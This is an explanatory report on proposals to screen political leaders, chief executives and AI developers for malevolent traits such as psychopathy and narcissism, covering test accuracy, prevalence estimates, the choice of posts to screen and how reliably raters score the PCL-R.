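# Screening and vetting political leaders and AI developers for malevolent traits

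## What screening for malevolence means and who proposed it

Screening for malevolence is a proposal to give everyone who seeks or holds a given powerful post the same standard test for traits that would make them dangerous in that role, such as being indifferent to other people's suffering or enjoying it. Vetting is the older and looser practice of investigating one person's record and conduct to judge whether they suit the post. Researchers who study ruthless managers have discussed screening company staff since at least 2010, and later writers extended the idea to politicians and people who build advanced AI. The most ambitious version would use a test that a clever candidate cannot cheat, but no such test exists yet.

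### Malevolence and the dark traits

*What is malevolence?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in autumn 2024, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, the well-being of others. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good.) The definition covers people who want others to suffer and people who are indifferent to others' suffering. Because malevolence in this sense is a disposition, someone can have it before they have harmed anyone, which is why testing for it is attractive and a large part of why it is contentious.

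Psychologists mostly study malevolence through four overlapping traits, the dark tetrad. Older work often leaves out sadism and speaks of a dark triad. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, build their case for screening on all four:

- Psychopathy is callousness, manipulation and lack of guilt, in most definitions joined with impulsive and antisocial conduct. Example: a manager ruins a project, blames a subordinate and shows no regret when the truth comes out.
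- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance together with an excessive need for admiration. Example: a dictator pours state resources into a cult of his own personality.
- Machiavellianism is the strategic use of other people for one's own ends, whatever it costs them. Example: an official befriends a rival, learns his plans and sells them to his enemies a week before the vote.
- Sadism is enjoyment of causing or watching the suffering of others. Example: according to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film of the 1944 plotters' executions and had it shown repeatedly.

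Conduct alone rarely shows which trait is behind it. Clive Boddy, a professor of leadership who studies what he calls corporate psychopaths, says in Curtin University's *Collaborate, ideate, exterminate… Could you be working with a ‘corporate psychopath’?* that they bully because they enjoy damaging people and because the confusion helps them get ahead while everyone else is distracted. By the definitions above, the first motive is sadistic and the second Machiavellian, but Boddy attributes both to psychopathy.

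Three psychologists, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler, asked what the dark traits have in common. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, they ran online surveys with more than 2,500 people from German panels. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I know that I am special because everyone keeps telling me so." The statements covered nine traits, including egoism, spitefulness and the four in the tetrad, and people who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the rest. The researchers call this common core the D factor and define it as a tendency to pursue one's own advantage while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. They compare it to general intelligence, which psychologists inferred because people who do well on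 one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others.

The D factor is useful in designing a screen because evidence of one kind of bad conduct bears on the others. A candidate who likes to humiliate people is more likely to lie or steal as well. But a single D score hides differences that may matter in a particular post. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the same three researchers note that people high in psychopathy may hardly notice the harm they do, while Machiavellian people notice and don't care, and sadistic people may enjoy it. Most of the data also came from self-report surveys in which no job depended on the answers.

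All these traits are matters of degree. Althaus and Baumann point out that slight Machiavellian or sadistic tendencies are common. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture. Researchers and clinicians draw a line somewhere in between and call the people beyond it psychopaths, though *What is malevolence?* describes such lines as relatively arbitrary. Someone who treats malevolence as all or nothing will make the mistake of clearing any candidate who shows sincere conviction or real kindness. Stalin repeatedly risked death and imprisonment for the communist cause, yet according to the essay he probably had elevated dark traits.

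### What a test does with 100 people

Suppose that 100 people apply for a post and 10 of them have a trait the employer wants to avoid. The base rate, the share of the group with the trait, is 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and the base rate is on the high side.) Each applicant takes a test scored from 0 to 40, and the employer looks more closely at anyone who scores 25 or more. A score of 25 is the cut-off, the point at which the employer's decision changes.

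| | Has the trait | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 25 or more (flagged) | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Scores below 25 (cleared) | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom the test clears, here 81 out of 90, or 90 per cent. Even at these rates, only 8 of the 17 people flagged have the trait, a positive predictive value of 47 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 30 might leave 7 people flagged, 5 of whom have the trait. This would reduce the number of applicants wrongly flagged from 9 to 2, but the test would miss half of those with the trait.

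Reliability is how closely scores agree across repeated measurements or different raters. If an applicant scores 28 on Monday and 15 on Friday, whether they fall above the cut-off may depend on the day they are tested. Validity is how well a score reflects the trait it is meant to measure or predicts the outcome it is used to predict. Even a perfectly reliable test can be invalid if, for example, it measures bluntness instead of malevolence.

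Because the traits are continuous, the table depends on two chosen thresholds, the test's cut-off score and the level of the traits that separates the 10 from the 90. The overall sensitivity can also hide a failure. If the 2 applicants the test missed are the 2 who worked out what it measured, its sensitivity can be 80 per cent across the whole group and zero among the people who most need catching.

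### The case for a test that resists gaming

Althaus and Baumann's essay centres on that last problem. They wrote it for readers concerned with the very long-term future, and they focus on heads of government, chief executives and people who control transformative technology. Their argument has four steps.

Althaus and Baumann start from the claim that malevolent people sometimes gain great power and do great harm with it, and cite Hitler, Mao and Stalin as the main examples. They add that people with elevated dark traits might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because the traits often come with a hunger for power and could help in getting it. They acknowledge that much of this rests on hindsight. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did terrible things and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Political instability and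 extremist ideology may also explain the atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann reply that individuals plausibly make a difference at least in autocracies, where much depends on one person. They cite Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose within an autocratic system and nevertheless enacted relatively beneficial policies. This is a reasonable answer, but a handful of biographies can't establish how large the difference is.

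Malevolent people with good impulse control are hard to detect, because clinicians usually diagnose a personality disorder after someone has run into serious trouble or been sent for treatment by a court, and people with good impulse control seldom end up in either position. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy therefore comes from prisoners, who were caught. Althaus and Baumann use the example of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a list of 20 items that a trained rater scores from an interview and records. One group of items covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. They think a person who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than one who scores high on both, because impulsive behavior is less likely to keep that person from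 reaching office. *What is malevolence?* offers some reassurance: callousness and impulsiveness tend to go together, and impulsive people are, other things being equal, worse at winning and keeping power. Callous people with good impulse control may therefore be rare, but they are also the ones who remain when reckless people are filtered out.

The third step is that the available tests would not stop such a person. Most measures of dark traits are interviews or self-report questionnaires, and an intelligent candidate can lie in both. Ratings by colleagues are harder to manipulate, but a candidate may have charmed the colleagues or may bribe them. On this view, the field needs a manipulation-proof measure, meaning a test whose result the person tested cannot easily control.

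Althaus and Baumann write that many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent, but the suspicion never became common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and knows that others know that they know. Without common knowledge, anyone who speaks up does so alone and risks reprisals, and supporters can dismiss the accusation as slander. A trusted test result, available before the person takes office, would let the doubters act together. Althaus and Baumann compare the test's role as an "objective arbiter of good intentions" to the role of experiments in science.

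This step matters most and requires the most. Besides a valid test that resists gaming, it needs strong norms that leaders take the test and wide public trust in the result. Mao came to power by winning a civil war, so nobody could have required him to take one. Althaus and Baumann also raise what they call a frightening possibility, that some voters may want leaders who are at least moderately malevolent, in which case public knowledge of a candidate's malevolence might win votes. The argument is stronger for appointed posts, where a board or a minister can insist on a test. Althaus and Baumann note that security clearances already involve intrusive checks that no one would accept for a routine job. They also argue that the measures would be worth having even if only a few companies or government departments used them.

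Althaus and Baumann offer several reasons why there has been so little interest in developing a test for malevolence. The work is difficult and, where it involves brain imaging, expensive. Companies and parties sometimes benefit from a ruthless leader. Most people probably overrate their own ability to spot malevolence, so they see no need for a test. And most elected or appointed government posts require no tests of intelligence, knowledge or personality.

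### From company boards to AI laboratories

Boddy had come to the idea of screening differently, through research on bullying and bad management. *Leaders without ethics in global business*, which he wrote with two colleagues in 2010, drew on a 2008 survey of 346 white-collar workers and reported more psychopathy at senior levels of companies than at junior ones. It listed employee screening among the resulting ethical problems. Boddy (2015), in *Psychopathic leadership a case study of a corporate psychopath CEO*, then described a British charity under a new chief executive. Two middle managers rated the chief executive on a ten-item measure of corporate psychopathy; one found all ten characteristics and the other found most of them. Staff left, revenue fell, and commitment and innovation declined. Boddy concluded that companies should "screen leadership candidates for psychopathy because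 organisational success and psychopathy are inimical". This is weak evidence for a general policy, because it comes from one charity and two raters who had worked there and seen it decline.

Proposals to screen politicians followed soon after. In *Psychopathy screening for public leadership*, Boddy (2016) sought to "re-open a debate" on whether candidates for public office should face screening, and acknowledged that psychopathy researchers had been divided on it. The paper reviews existing literature and reports no new experiment. Boddy hopes that screening might help to prevent illegal wars and crimes against humanity. In the Curtin University article he goes further, saying that all top political and organisational leaders should undergo comprehensive testing before they may stand. His practical advice to companies, as the science news site SciTechDaily reports it, is to improve reference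 checks and use more psychometric testing for senior appointments. Boddy would therefore make more use of tools that employers can already buy, but Althaus and Baumann think a capable manipulator can beat most of them.

Steve Taylor, a psychologist at Leeds Beckett University, brought the proposal to a wider public in April 2021. Taylor (2021), in *How to stop psychopaths and narcissists from winning positions of power*, cited Boddy's advice to companies and asked for something similar in politics. He wanted every government to employ psychologists to assess potential leaders. He expected little from personality tests, for the same reason as Althaus and Baumann, and preferred that psychologists examine a candidate's life history by interviewing former supervisors, co-workers, schoolteachers and university tutors. In this report's terms, that is closer to vetting than to screening. In September,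 Taylor (2021) published a longer version, *The problem of pathocracy*. He took the word "pathocracy" from the Polish psychologist Andrzej Lobaczewski, who used it for government by a small pathological minority. Taylor admitted that he had no clear strategy for carrying out such assessments. He also wrote that there is no objective standard of goodness or malevolence, an awkward concession for a supporter of assessment. If he is right, the arbiter that Althaus and Baumann hope for could measure callousness well enough and still fail to settle a dispute between two groups of voters who each think the other's leader is malevolent.

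Other psychologists were not persuaded. In The Psychologist's *Psychology's role in preventing pathocracy* (2021), a page of readers' replies, the clinical psychologist Jenny Webb warned that the profession would invite a charge of "self-serving grandiosity". She preferred to examine the institutions that let ruthless people rise and the conditions that win them public support. Richard Hammersley, a health psychologist, gave five reasons against assessing politicians. One was that some psychologists would happily use assessment as a weapon. Althaus and Baumann see a similar danger in governments that might brand their opponents psychopaths. A more fundamental reason was that ordinary people, convinced that morality, history or God was on their side, have carried out some of the world's worst atrocities. Even a perfect test for dark traits would have cleared these people. Althaus has since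 moved some way towards this view. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he names fanatical ideologies alongside malevolent traits as his main worries.

In *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, Jamie Harris (2024) argued for developing better measures of malevolence to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential) and risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Harris's list of posts to screen was longer than earlier ones, naming political candidates, civil servants, and staff at effective altruist organisations and laboratories working on artificial general intelligence. Harris also suggested trying the measures at smaller AI companies before the leading ones. A party might screen politicians before they stand for election, before they are offered a ministry, and before they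 seek re-election.

Harris also distinguished two ways of using a result. A binding cut-off rejects everyone above a set score, regardless of their other strengths. Under advisory use, the people hiring can give the score as much weight as they like. With the 100 applicants above, a binding cut-off of 25 would turn away 17 people, 9 of them wrongly. Under advisory use, the panel might check those 17 people's references more closely and could clear the 9. It could also clear a charming candidate among the other 8, because advisory use still relies on the human judgement that the test was meant to correct. Harris expects advisory use to come first because organisations will accept it more easily, with binding cut-offs possibly following later.

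Harris, like Althaus and Baumann, thinks a manipulation-proof measure still has to be developed. In their 2020 essay, Althaus and Baumann suggest that brain measures might be especially hard to fake but would probably require substantial scientific progress, and they note that they had not investigated the question in detail. Harris's research agenda starts with literature reviews and feasibility studies, and he argues that noisy, imperfect screening is probably better than none in the meantime. This is more plausible if the test misses people at random, since it would still remove some of the dangerous ones. If the most skilful liars can pass it, they could use their results to reassure anyone who doubts them.

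## Choosing which traits and which posts to screen

The designers of a screen have to decide what harm they fear and who could cause it before they choose a test, because the trait to measure depends on both. An impulsive officer who handles nuclear weapons could do lasting damage in an hour, but an impulsive politician will probably alienate the people whose support he needs before he reaches high office. A patient, callous politician may keep that support long enough to get there.

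### Callousness with self-control

The callous but self-controlled people whom Althaus and Baumann consider most dangerous may stay out of trouble, and some might also pretend to have the opposite personality. Many dictators presented themselves, often successfully, as selfless visionaries.

Research on prisoners reveals little about psychopathic people who stay out of prison, and the standard test for psychopathy, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is also geared towards criminals. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira et al., 2021) traces the modern concept to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s defined psychopathy by shallow emotion and lack of remorse behind a normal exterior. He held that some psychopaths never commit a crime. Robert Hare drew on Cleckley's description for the PCL-R, but he developed it with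 prisoners and included items on juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. A minister with a clean record scores zero on those items, however callous he is.

*What is malevolence?* argues that impulsive people are worse at winning power, citing research that links the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy to imprisonment, psychiatric admission and homelessness. But the claim that self-control makes callous people more dangerous in office is still an inference.

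A screen could also define psychopathy too broadly. Iowa State University (2018), in a release about research discussed below, lists three elements of the psychopathic profile at work: boldness (interpersonal dominance), disinhibition (impulsivity) and meanness (lack of empathy). *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* found that subordinates who saw their managers as bold tended to describe them as less abusive, while meanness and disinhibition went with more abuse. Boldness also predicted better self-reported performance later. Some of this may be a halo effect, in which subordinates who like a boss rate the boss well on everything, and bold people may also overrate their own work. Even so, a screen that counts boldness toward the total score could reject candidates for a quality that is harmless or even helpful.

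How to combine the scores depends on how successful psychopaths differ from other psychopaths. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* distinguishes three models. In the differential-severity model, successful psychopaths have a milder form of the condition, so one total score would be enough. In the moderated-expression model, they have the full condition, but something else, such as intelligence or self-control, changes how it shows, so the screen must measure that too. In the differential-configuration model, they have a different mix of traits, perhaps much meanness and little disinhibition, and a total score would not identify them. Althaus and Baumann's worry fits either of the last two models, which is a reason to record separate scores.

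For some posts, screening should also cover traits outside the dark tetrad, such as spitefulness. *What is malevolence?* uses "spitefulness" to mean a willingness to harm others even when doing so also harms oneself. Most safeguards work by threatening punishment, which a spiteful person may accept. Spitefulness matters more in posts where someone could do great damage in a single act than in posts where they would need years of cooperation from others.

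### How common the traits are

Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of psychopathy in adults outside prisons and clinics, covering 16 samples and 11,497 people. They estimated a prevalence of 4.5 per cent, but individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, and the estimate varies widely with the instrument used and the people tested.

| Samples included | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
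|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or one of its versions | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

The effects of the instrument and the type of sample are hard to separate. When Sanz-García and colleagues entered both in one model, the type of sample still had a significant effect, but the effect of the instrument fell just short of significance. The PCL-R may therefore give lower figures partly because of the people researchers tested with it.

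The 12.9 per cent figure for organisations could easily be misused as a base rate for bosses. It comes from three studies of a total of 668 people: 203 American managers and professionals, 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, almost half of whom had junior jobs. The purchasing study counted anyone who scored at least one and a half standard deviations above the average of a reference group. In any group with normally distributed scores, about 7 per cent of people score that far above the group's average, so the researchers' choice of threshold partly determined the result.

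A later Spanish study shows how much the definition of psychopathy matters. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues gave 682 people a general personality questionnaire and applied six definitions to the answers. All six required several traits to differ from the sample's average at once, and all six gave a low rate.

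*What is malevolence?* prefers the 4.5 per cent estimate to the 1.2 per cent one because, it argues, the PCL-R puts too much weight on criminal behaviour. That objection is fair, but the higher estimate is also weak because most of the studies behind it used self-report questionnaires. Neither figure counts callous people with good self-control. Any estimate from 1 to 5 per cent is defensible for planning a screen.

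Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder vary for a similar reason. *What is malevolence?* describes a survey of 43,093 American adults in which 6.2 per cent had at least five of the nine symptoms and suffered social or occupational trouble from at least one. The figure fell to 1.0 per cent when every symptom counted had to cause distress or impairment. The strict rule makes sense for clinicians but not for screening leaders, because narcissists whose symptoms cause them no trouble are more likely to become leaders.

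Web surveys have far larger samples. More than two million people have taken a questionnaire on the D factor at DarkFactor.org, run by the researchers who proposed it. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3 per cent of visitors score at least 4 out of 5 on average, which means agreeing with the typical dark statement and disagreeing with the typical kind one. It considers such answers concerning in anyone with significant influence over transformative AI. In a separate dataset of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, 16.7 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked received two.

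The DarkFactor.org figure cannot serve as a base rate for the public, let alone for leaders. People chose to visit the site, and those curious about their dark traits may differ from those who are not. A large sample doesn't correct for this, and adjusting for age or sex helps only if visitors otherwise resemble non-visitors of the same age and sex.

A different problem with the 16.7 per cent figure is that it rests on a single statement. Respondents who agree may be thinking of a rapist or a war criminal, in which case they are expressing a belief in harsh punishment more than a taste for cruelty. The essay says that around 4 per cent of respondents might have answered insincerely, but that more people probably hide such wishes than invent them. It also calls for research on how people understand the items and for data on behaviour. Without that evidence, the survey shows only that many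 people will endorse a cruel statement when their answer has no consequences.

### Business leaders

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) is the best-known study of psychopathy among managers and the American one in the pooled estimate. It assessed 203 people whom seven companies had picked for management development programmes. Babiak, a consultant to all seven, scored each person on the PCL-R from meetings, personnel records and conversations with colleagues. Four-fifths scored between 0 and 3 out of 40. Eight people, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more, the usual research threshold for psychopathy. When the scores were converted to the shorter version of the PCL-R, the managers' average was slightly below that of an American community sample, but 3 per cent of the managers reached the equivalent threshold, compared with 0.2 per cent of the community sample.

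The researchers compared the psychopathy scores with the companies' appraisals, which were available for about two-thirds of the group. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) Psychopathy correlated positively with ratings of communication skills (.33), strategic thinking (.30) and creativity (.27). It correlated negatively with being a team player (−.71), management style (−.49) and overall performance appraisal (−.41). It did not correlate with rank in the company (.02). Babiak and colleagues summed up the pattern as style over substance and noted that some high scorers had kept their place among their companies' future leaders despite bad reviews.

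Babiak's study found no link between psychopathy and rank, whereas Boddy's survey found more psychopathy at senior levels. These results may not conflict, because employers had already singled out everyone in Babiak's sample, so the study cannot show whether psychopathy helps people get that far. The sample was also not random, one rater did all the scoring, and the headline percentage is based on eight people. Neither of the two employees dismissed for poor performance during the study had scored high. Two high scorers were under disciplinary review, and both took legal action against their employers.

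Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 independent samples. They found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. These tendencies had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style that relies on inspiring people and developing their abilities. The researchers concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown".

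The averages hide a difference between men and women. In men, psychopathic tendencies were weakly correlated with both becoming a leader and being effective. In women, they had almost no correlation with becoming a leader and were correlated with lower effectiveness. Because many of the effectiveness ratings came from supervisors, peers and subordinates, the difference may partly reflect how raters judge men and women. Harms called it a gender bias. An employer who validates a screen against such ratings could build the bias into it, so that the screen penalizes women for traits it tolerates in men.

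The relationships were also slightly curved. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for a leader, because some boldness helps with hard decisions. They still consider the failure to screen out destructive men a real concern, because leaders hold so much power. Their weak correlations are consistent with this concern, since a correlation across thousands of ordinary managers mostly reflects differences in the middle of the range and provides little information about the few people with the highest scores.

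*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissists are neither better nor worse at leading but are more likely to become leaders, and that their extraversion can explain why. A screen for narcissism could therefore penalise sociable people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O’Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and linked both Machiavellianism and psychopathy to poorer job performance.

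### The missing criterion

A test's criterion is the outcome it is meant to predict. In the studies above, the criteria are promotion, job performance and colleagues' opinions. Someone who proposes to screen heads of government instead wants to predict whether a leader will start a needless war, order a massacre or override a safety warning that turns out to be right. No dataset links leaders' test scores from before they took office to catastrophic decisions they made in office.

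Powerful people seldom take these tests, and even if every leader agreed to, catastrophes would still be rare, which makes their causes hard to study. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers tested 1,000 leaders, 100 of them highly callous, and that callousness tripled the risk of a catastrophic decision. If five of the 1,000 made such a decision, the researchers should expect one or two of the five to be callous. If callousness made no difference, they should expect none or one. Chance alone could easily produce either result, so even a study much larger than any feasible one would not establish whether callousness raises the risk.

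Judging past leaders instead introduces hindsight bias. Research on prisoners does have objective outcomes, and Sanz-García and colleagues note that the PCL-R has a record of predicting violence and reoffending among them. But applying this to cabinet ministers assumes that psychopathy works the same way in people without criminal records, and that whatever leads someone to commit assault also leads them to give bad orders. Even the research on ordinary workplaces is limited. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of the dark triad in organisations, found that most studies surveyed participants only once and relied on self-reports.

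Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent leaders make international conflict, corruption and recklessness in a crisis more likely, but they call the evidence "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in the links. To be honest about this evidence, people designing a screen would have to claim less for it than its advocates hope. They could aim to predict harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as bullying, falsified reports and retaliation against people who raise concerns, and treat any connection with catastrophe as an assumption.

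### Personality against circumstances

Althaus and Baumann accept much of the view that circumstances and ideology explain atrocities better than a leader's character does. They agree that economic, political and ideological forces largely shape history, and that many wars would happen without malevolent leaders. But they cite Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain as individuals who made a difference, who all rose under fairly autocratic regimes and governed comparatively well.

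They also argue that ideology and personality are not separate explanations. In several studies they cite, people with dark traits were more likely to hold extreme political views and to support political violence. If so, a historian who blames an atrocity on ideology may be describing one way that personality contributed to it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats ideology as a complete alternative to personality, but the evidence comes from surveys, and many people adopt violent ideologies for other reasons.

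Circumstances can also determine who rises to power. *What is malevolence?* cites political scientist Jeff Colgan's argument that revolutionary politics selects for ambitious, ruthless people who tolerate risk. The essay adds that some environments, such as North Korea's leadership, may select so strongly for malevolence that its prevalence in the population hardly matters. Screening would be of little use there because the people it is meant to stop would control it.

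A workplace study suggests that character and circumstances act together. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) reports that researchers compared leaders' meanness with subordinates' ratings of their team's work. When leaders had a lot of power, subordinates of mean leaders tended to rate their team's performance lower than subordinates of other leaders did. Poor team performance is far less serious than an atrocity, but the result supports choosing which posts to screen on the principle that personality matters most where little else constrains the person.

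### Choosing the posts

Two useful questions for deciding which posts to screen are what one person in the post could do before anyone stopped them, and who is already in a position to stop them. Seniority is a poor guide, because some junior employees can do more damage alone than their managers can. The answers below to these two questions are typical, but they vary between countries and companies.

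| Post | Harm one person could do alone | Checks already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Order military action; in some states, order the use of nuclear weapons | Elections, legislature, courts and removal procedures, most of them slow; usually no personality test |
| Minister | Misuse a department's powers, target opponents, suppress warnings | Dismissal by the head of government, parliamentary questions, courts, officials who object |
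| Weapons officer | Sabotage equipment or leak secrets; launch alone only if safeguards fail | Two-person rules, physical locks and codes, security clearance, continuing reliability checks |
| Chief executive | Hide a dangerous defect, force a reckless release, drive out critics | Board, auditors, regulators and shareholders; weaker if the chief executive controls the board |
| Engineer with access to model weights | Copy or leak the weights, or tamper with them | Access limits, activity logs, approval by a second person, pre-employment checks |

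Of the five, the weapons officer faces the closest scrutiny but can do little harm alone if the safeguards work, while a head of government can do the most harm and usually takes no test. This is because an employer can impose conditions on an officer, whereas voters and parties choose a head of government and may not want a test. Babiak and colleagues observe that organisations likewise rarely use measures of psychopathology except for critical public safety staff, such as police officers and nuclear plant operators, partly because they fear lawsuits and breaching privacy law.

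The traits to screen for depend on the post. Heads of government act through other people and usually need years to reach office, so callousness and manipulativeness deserve the most attention. For weapons officers, impulsiveness and unreliability matter at least as much. Ministers resemble heads of government, except that someone can dismiss them, and a prime minister who wants a ruthless minister may favor a candidate because of a bad screening result.

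Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system. An engineer might leak them out of spite, anger, greed or principle, and even one leak is irreversible. Screening for malevolence addresses only some of these motives. For this post, limiting how many people can copy the weights may achieve more than testing everyone who can.

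Chief executive is the most practical powerful post to screen first. A board can require an assessment before appointing one, and there are enough companies for researchers to compare the results with later complaints, staff departures and regulatory findings. Those records would show whether the test predicts any serious harm by people in power, though they would not supply the missing criterion.

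## Rating psychopathy by interview and records

If a board asks a psychologist to assess a prospective chief executive for psychopathy, the psychologist will probably mention the PCL-R first. *Predicting Institutional Violence* (Schmid, García-López et al., 2025) describes it as the most widely used and most thoroughly validated measure of psychopathy in the world. Most of that validation was done in prisons and secure hospitals, so the board needs to know how much of the method depends on a criminal past.

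### From file to score

The rater usually begins with the records, which for a prisoner may include court documents, staff reports and psychiatric assessments. The rater then conducts a semi-structured interview, which covers set topics but leaves room to pursue an interesting answer. Schmid and colleagues' research assistants read each man's prison documents and then talked to him for up to two hours about his family, social life and legal history. Reading the records first helps the rater catch lies. If a man says he has never hit anyone but his file lists two assaults, the rater learns something about his honesty as well as his temper.

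The rater then scores 20 items, giving 0 if an item does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it applies. The scores describe the person's whole life, not just recent behaviour, and add up to a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually set the threshold for psychopathy at 30, including in many studies that compare the brains of psychopathic and other prisoners, but some use 25. According to the manual, the average offender scores about 22.

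Eighteen of the items are divided between two factors. Factor 1 covers personality and has an interpersonal facet (how the person treats others) and an affective facet (which emotions the person feels or lacks). Factor 2 covers conduct and has a lifestyle facet and an antisocial facet. The other two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, count only towards the total score.

A shorter screening version, the PCL:SV, has 12 items and a maximum score of 24, with a common cut-off of 18. Six items cover personality and six cover conduct, so each factor is scored from 0 to 12. The PCL:SV covers antisocial behaviour in general and has no item on revoked parole, which makes it more suitable for people outside the criminal justice system.

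### An executive with a clean record

Imagine a 52-year-old chief executive of a mining company who has never been arrested. He charmed the board into appointing him and took credit for a deal that his deputy negotiated. He also hid a safety report. When an accident killed two workers, he blamed the site manager and asked about the share price. He shouts at assistants, gets bored easily, breaks promises when others bear the cost, and has had several affairs. A rater might score him like this:

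| Part of the PCL-R | Items and scores | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1, interpersonal | Superficial charm 2, grandiosity 2, pathological lying 1, manipulation 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Factor 1, affective | Lack of remorse 2, shallow emotion 1, callousness 2, failure to accept responsibility 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Factor 2, lifestyle | Need for stimulation 1, living off others 0, lack of realistic goals 0, impulsivity 0, irresponsibility 1 | 2 of 10 |
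| Factor 2, antisocial | Poor behavioural control 1, early behaviour problems 0, juvenile delinquency 0, revoked parole 0, varied criminal record 0 | 1 of 10 |
| Neither factor | Promiscuity 1, many short marriages 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | | 18 of 40 |

His total is below the average for offenders and far below either cut-off, although he has 14 of the 16 points for personality.

Scoring 0 on the three items that require contact with the law (juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal record) lowers the highest possible total from 40 to 34, so a score of 30 is still possible. The bigger obstacle is the rest of Factor 2, where high scores are hard to combine with a successful career. Someone with full marks for personality and none for conduct would score 16, or 20 with full marks on the two items that belong to neither factor. A habitual thief with 18 points for conduct and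 7 for personality would score 25.

Raters can omit items that they cannot score and scale up the rest. *Predicting violent infractions in a Swiss state penitentiary* (Endrass, Rossegger and colleagues, 2008) accepted up to four omissions per person. Leaving out the three criminal items would raise the executive's total to about 21, so a board comparing candidates has to make sure its raters follow the same rule. Eight managers in Babiak's study scored 30 or more. Unless Babiak scaled up for omitted items, any of them with a clean record must have scored high on lifestyle as well as personality, so they may not have been the self-controlled type that worries Althaus and Baumann.

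The screening version has the same problem. The executive might score 14, with 12 points for personality and 2 for conduct. *Effectiveness of an Individual Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention for Serious, Young Male Violent Offenders* (Lardén, Högström and Långström, 2021), a Swedish treatment trial, reported an average score of about 13 among 81 young men convicted of crimes such as robbery and assault, with about 5 points for personality and 8 for conduct. A board that saw only the totals would think the executive was much like the average young offender.

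### How far raters agree

Researchers measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give everyone identical scores and close to 0 when the scores are useless for telling who is more psychopathic. Schmid and colleagues cite .87 for research settings and figures from .45 to .92 for ordinary professional use. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports lower figures of .42 for Belgian offenders whom different raters scored in prison and in hospital, and .39 for opposing experts in American trials over whether to detain sex offenders after their sentences.

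In *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020), the scores of 385 maximum-security prisoners had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. With that spread, agreement of .87 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points in a single score. At .42 the error is about 5 points, enough to separate an average offender from one near the cut-off. Individual disagreements can be far larger. At a death-penalty hearing in Texas in 2001, one expert gave the defendant 31 and another 9.5.

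Raters agree more in research than in practice partly because of how researchers measure agreement. Two research raters often read the same file and watch the same interview, so they differ only in how they interpret the evidence. In practice, each expert usually conducts a separate interview, and one may have records that the other lacks. Research teams also retrain or replace raters who disagree too much with the others, while a court or a company relies on whichever expert it hired. Palo Alto University reports that about 32 per cent of the variation in total scores among 558 Texan offenders came from differences between evaluators.

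Training seems to help. The differences between the Texan evaluators shrank when researchers looked only at the 11 of 14 who had attended a PCL-R workshop. The effect of experience is less clear. In another study, licensed clinicians who used files and interviews varied more in their scoring than trained graduate students who used files alone, but their scores predicted later violence better. Perhaps the clinicians noticed important things that the students missed and were also swayed by irrelevant ones.

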